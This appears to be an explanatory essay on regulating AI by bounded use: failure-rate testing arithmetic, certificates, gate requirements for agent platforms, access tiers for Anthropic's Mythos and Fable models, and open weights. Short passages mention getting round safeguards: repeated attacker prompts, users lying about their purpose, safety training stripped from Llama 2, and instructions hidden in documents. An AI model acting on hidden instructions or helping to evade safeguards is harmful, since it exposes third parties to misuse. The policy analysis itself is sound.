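Regulators define an automated vehicle's use by the conditions in which the system may drive, called its operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It originally allowed them only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

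California's Department of Motor Vehicles set similar limits when it gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for its Drive Pilot system in June 2023. The system could drive on certain highways in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, but not on city streets, in construction zones or in heavy rain. The state also requires manufacturers to certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside the stated conditions.

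A car can enforce limits like these because its sensors measure speed, location and light. An AI developer would find it much harder to enforce a rule that a model may look for software flaws only for defense, because a program's owner and a thief can send the same request.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a regulator will approve a system for one use only if it fails less than once in 10,000 times. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

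p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim, and one that allows two needs about 63,000. Even if every reading had been correct, the 1,501 cases in the AIM-NASH study would have ruled out only error rates above about 1 in 500.

A system that meets the limit can still fail such a test. One that fails on average once in 20,000 trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For one that fails once in 100,000 trials, the chance is 74%.

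The trials also have to come from the stated use. Suppose a system fails once in 500 times on a tenth of its real work and never on the rest. If testers leave out that tenth, the system will pass every trial, but in practice it will fail once in 5,000 times, twice the limit.

This arithmetic helps little against people trying to make the system fail. If a safeguard fails on one random prompt in 10,000, an attacker who tries 10,000 independent random prompts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once, and a skilled attacker will do better than random guessing.

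### A certificate for a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing a legal certificate on such limits. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer must show that the system's failure rate, including a margin for sampling error, is no higher than the limit. An outsider can repeat the test without seeing inside the model.

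This order separates a value judgment from a measurement. Levy and Perl compare the limit to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility. They argue that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in numbers, though China's pass marks come close.

To measure the failure rate, testers start with inputs the system handles correctly, such as photographs of pedestrians, and add many small random disturbances to each. For each disturbed image, they record the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, testers can estimate how often that confidence would be high enough to cause an error, even if no error occurred in the sample. They then average the estimates over many images and add the margin.

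Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, a standard from aviation. They divide this allowance among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

sum of (exposure × failure rate under that condition) ≤ limit

If the lens is scratched for 1% of driving time, the failure rate during that time can be 100 times that of a constant condition with the same share of the allowance.

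The example includes no measured results, and the limit looks out of reach. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, it is

margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

where α is the accepted chance that the true failure rate exceeds the bound. At 99% confidence, reducing the margin to one in a billion would take about 2 × 10^18 images. Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 150 million, or 5,000 times as many trials as the 3/n rule requires. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, and a regulator could choose a less demanding one.

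When researchers added typing errors to text for language models, the confidence values often didn't follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate. That is accurate enough to check a limit of 5%, but not a limit of 1 in 10,000, because the error could be 17 times as large as the limit itself.

The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar kinds of input, so it is better suited to showing that a system is competent at a defined task than to showing that criminals can't misuse it.

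### Requirements that nothing can offset

A maximum failure rate is one kind of gate, a requirement that a system must meet however well it does elsewhere. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) propose gates for companies that buy platforms for building AI agents in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*. They had studied a global bank's comparison of ten such platforms. A panel watched demonstrations and rated each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The winner scored 69.2 out of 90, but nobody had tested whether an attacker could make its agents misbehave.

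Under the proposal, a platform would first have to pass tests of, for example, whether its agents stay within their permissions, keep a complete record of their actions and resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. The bank would rank only the platforms that passed every test. It has not tried this yet, and its own comparison used only scores.

A gate needs evidence separate from the total score. In the bank's comparison, eight of the nine ratings had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, so a pass mark for any one of those eight would have added little protection. Ali and colleagues suspect that the panel was mostly rating its general impression of each demonstration.

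Each gate can also reject a sound platform by mistake. If each of six gates wrongly fails 5% of sound platforms, and the errors are independent, about 26% of sound platforms will fail at least one gate. Regulators should therefore use gates only for failures that strengths elsewhere could not make up for.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic has limited access to a general-purpose model, though no regulator required it to. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company gave early access to organisations such as Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services, so that they could secure important software before attackers had similar tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page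 account of the model, the first it had published for a model it wasn't selling.

Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

In June, Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 for the general public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected users, according to *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far* on the personal site mythos.one. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the same site, reports that Anthropic describes the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk cybersecurity and life sciences requests or passes them to an Opus model, from a less capable line. Mythos 5.1 relaxes these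 limits for vetted defenders and researchers.

The same capability results can therefore lead to different permissions for different users. The US order on frontier models applies the same idea with its "trusted partners". But Anthropic itself wrote the terms, chose the partners and judged the evidence, whereas PathAI had to persuade two regulators.

The limits also serve different purposes. The limits on AIM-NASH protect patients from a tool that may not work well outside its tested use, and the pathologist has no reason to evade them. Fable's limits protect other people from the user, who may lie about the purpose of a request or look for a way around the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did in June. Officials approving a product like Fable would need evidence about the safeguards and the vetting of users as well as the model's ability.

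Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have public bodies decide who gets access. They propose three tiers:

| Tier | Meant for | Access | Can people download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Broad, and anonymous if users wish | Yes |
| Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Stricter as capability rises | Sometimes |
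| Frontier | Vetted organisations | Identified, recorded and revocable | No |

Independent evaluators would assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record, then assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicates. A company therefore could not place a dangerous model in the bottom tier by calling it educational.

Fable 5's tier is less clear. Its underlying model would probably belong in the top tier, which would have kept it from the public, but evaluators might put the product lower because of its safeguards. Toh and Jain also describe the top tier as "at or near the frontier". That wording, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, could let a model drop to a less strict tier just because newer models had overtaken it.

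### When nobody can list the uses

People use general-purpose models for more purposes than any regulator could list. Approving even 20 uses, each with a maximum failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and its own sample, would require 600,000 trials without a failure, and users would soon think of other uses.

Regulators don't need a complete list, however. They could require approval only for uses where mistakes are serious, such as diagnosis. The company selling a diagnostic tool would apply for approval of that tool, whoever made the underlying model, and could use a capability profile to decide whether a trial was worth running. For dangerous abilities, regulators could list the forbidden uses instead of the permitted ones, which is roughly how Fable's safeguards work.

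Approval for a stated use does not cover serious uses that the company never advertised. A chatbot company can avoid making medical claims while millions of users ask the chatbot about their symptoms. A regulator could close this gap by also looking at how people use the product. It would then need usage data from the company, which would give users reason to worry about their privacy.

### Downloadable models

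A developer can't enforce limits on a model after people have downloaded it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. They argue that an evaluation of the original therefore says little about modified copies. They are right about safeguards and about results that find no dangerous ability. But if an evaluation finds a dangerous ability in the original, that result remains useful, because people can usually preserve the ability in a copy.

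Before release, testers can evaluate the model in the form attackers will have, without safeguards and with extra training. If that version is too dangerous, approval for a limited use offers no protection, and the regulator can only decide whether to let the developer publish the weights at all. Refusing has drawbacks, since open weights allow private use, independent research and adaptation to neglected languages. Toh and Jain would keep these benefits by restricting downloads mainly for frontier models.

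Bounded approval can still work for users who have something to lose. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a downloaded model would need approval for the tool and could lose that approval by breaking the terms. The developer also couldn't change the hospital's copy of the model without the hospital knowing.

### When the model changes

Test results describe one version of a system, and AI companies update their models often. The EMA therefore accepted AIM-NASH only in its "locked" state. Major changes may require a new qualification, and drug companies that use the tool in trials have to document even minor changes when they apply to sell a drug.

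Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company that makes an AI-enabled device can describe its planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each.

Such a plan works well for predictable changes, such as retraining an image reader for a new scanner, but less well for a new general-purpose model, which may have abilities its developer didn't foresee. A regulator could require the approved product to stay on the old model until the new one has passed the tests for the stated use. Levy and Perl propose rerunning the same certification test against the same limit after every material update.

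The cost depends on who grades the answers. A company that updated its model every week and ran 30,000 trials each time would need about 1.6 million trials a year. This may be affordable if a program can check the results, but not if each case needs several pathologists. Staying on the old version costs less, but many companies rent their models from developers that can withdraw them. A hospital product approved on this condition would also need a contract that keeps the tested version available until its replacement has passed.
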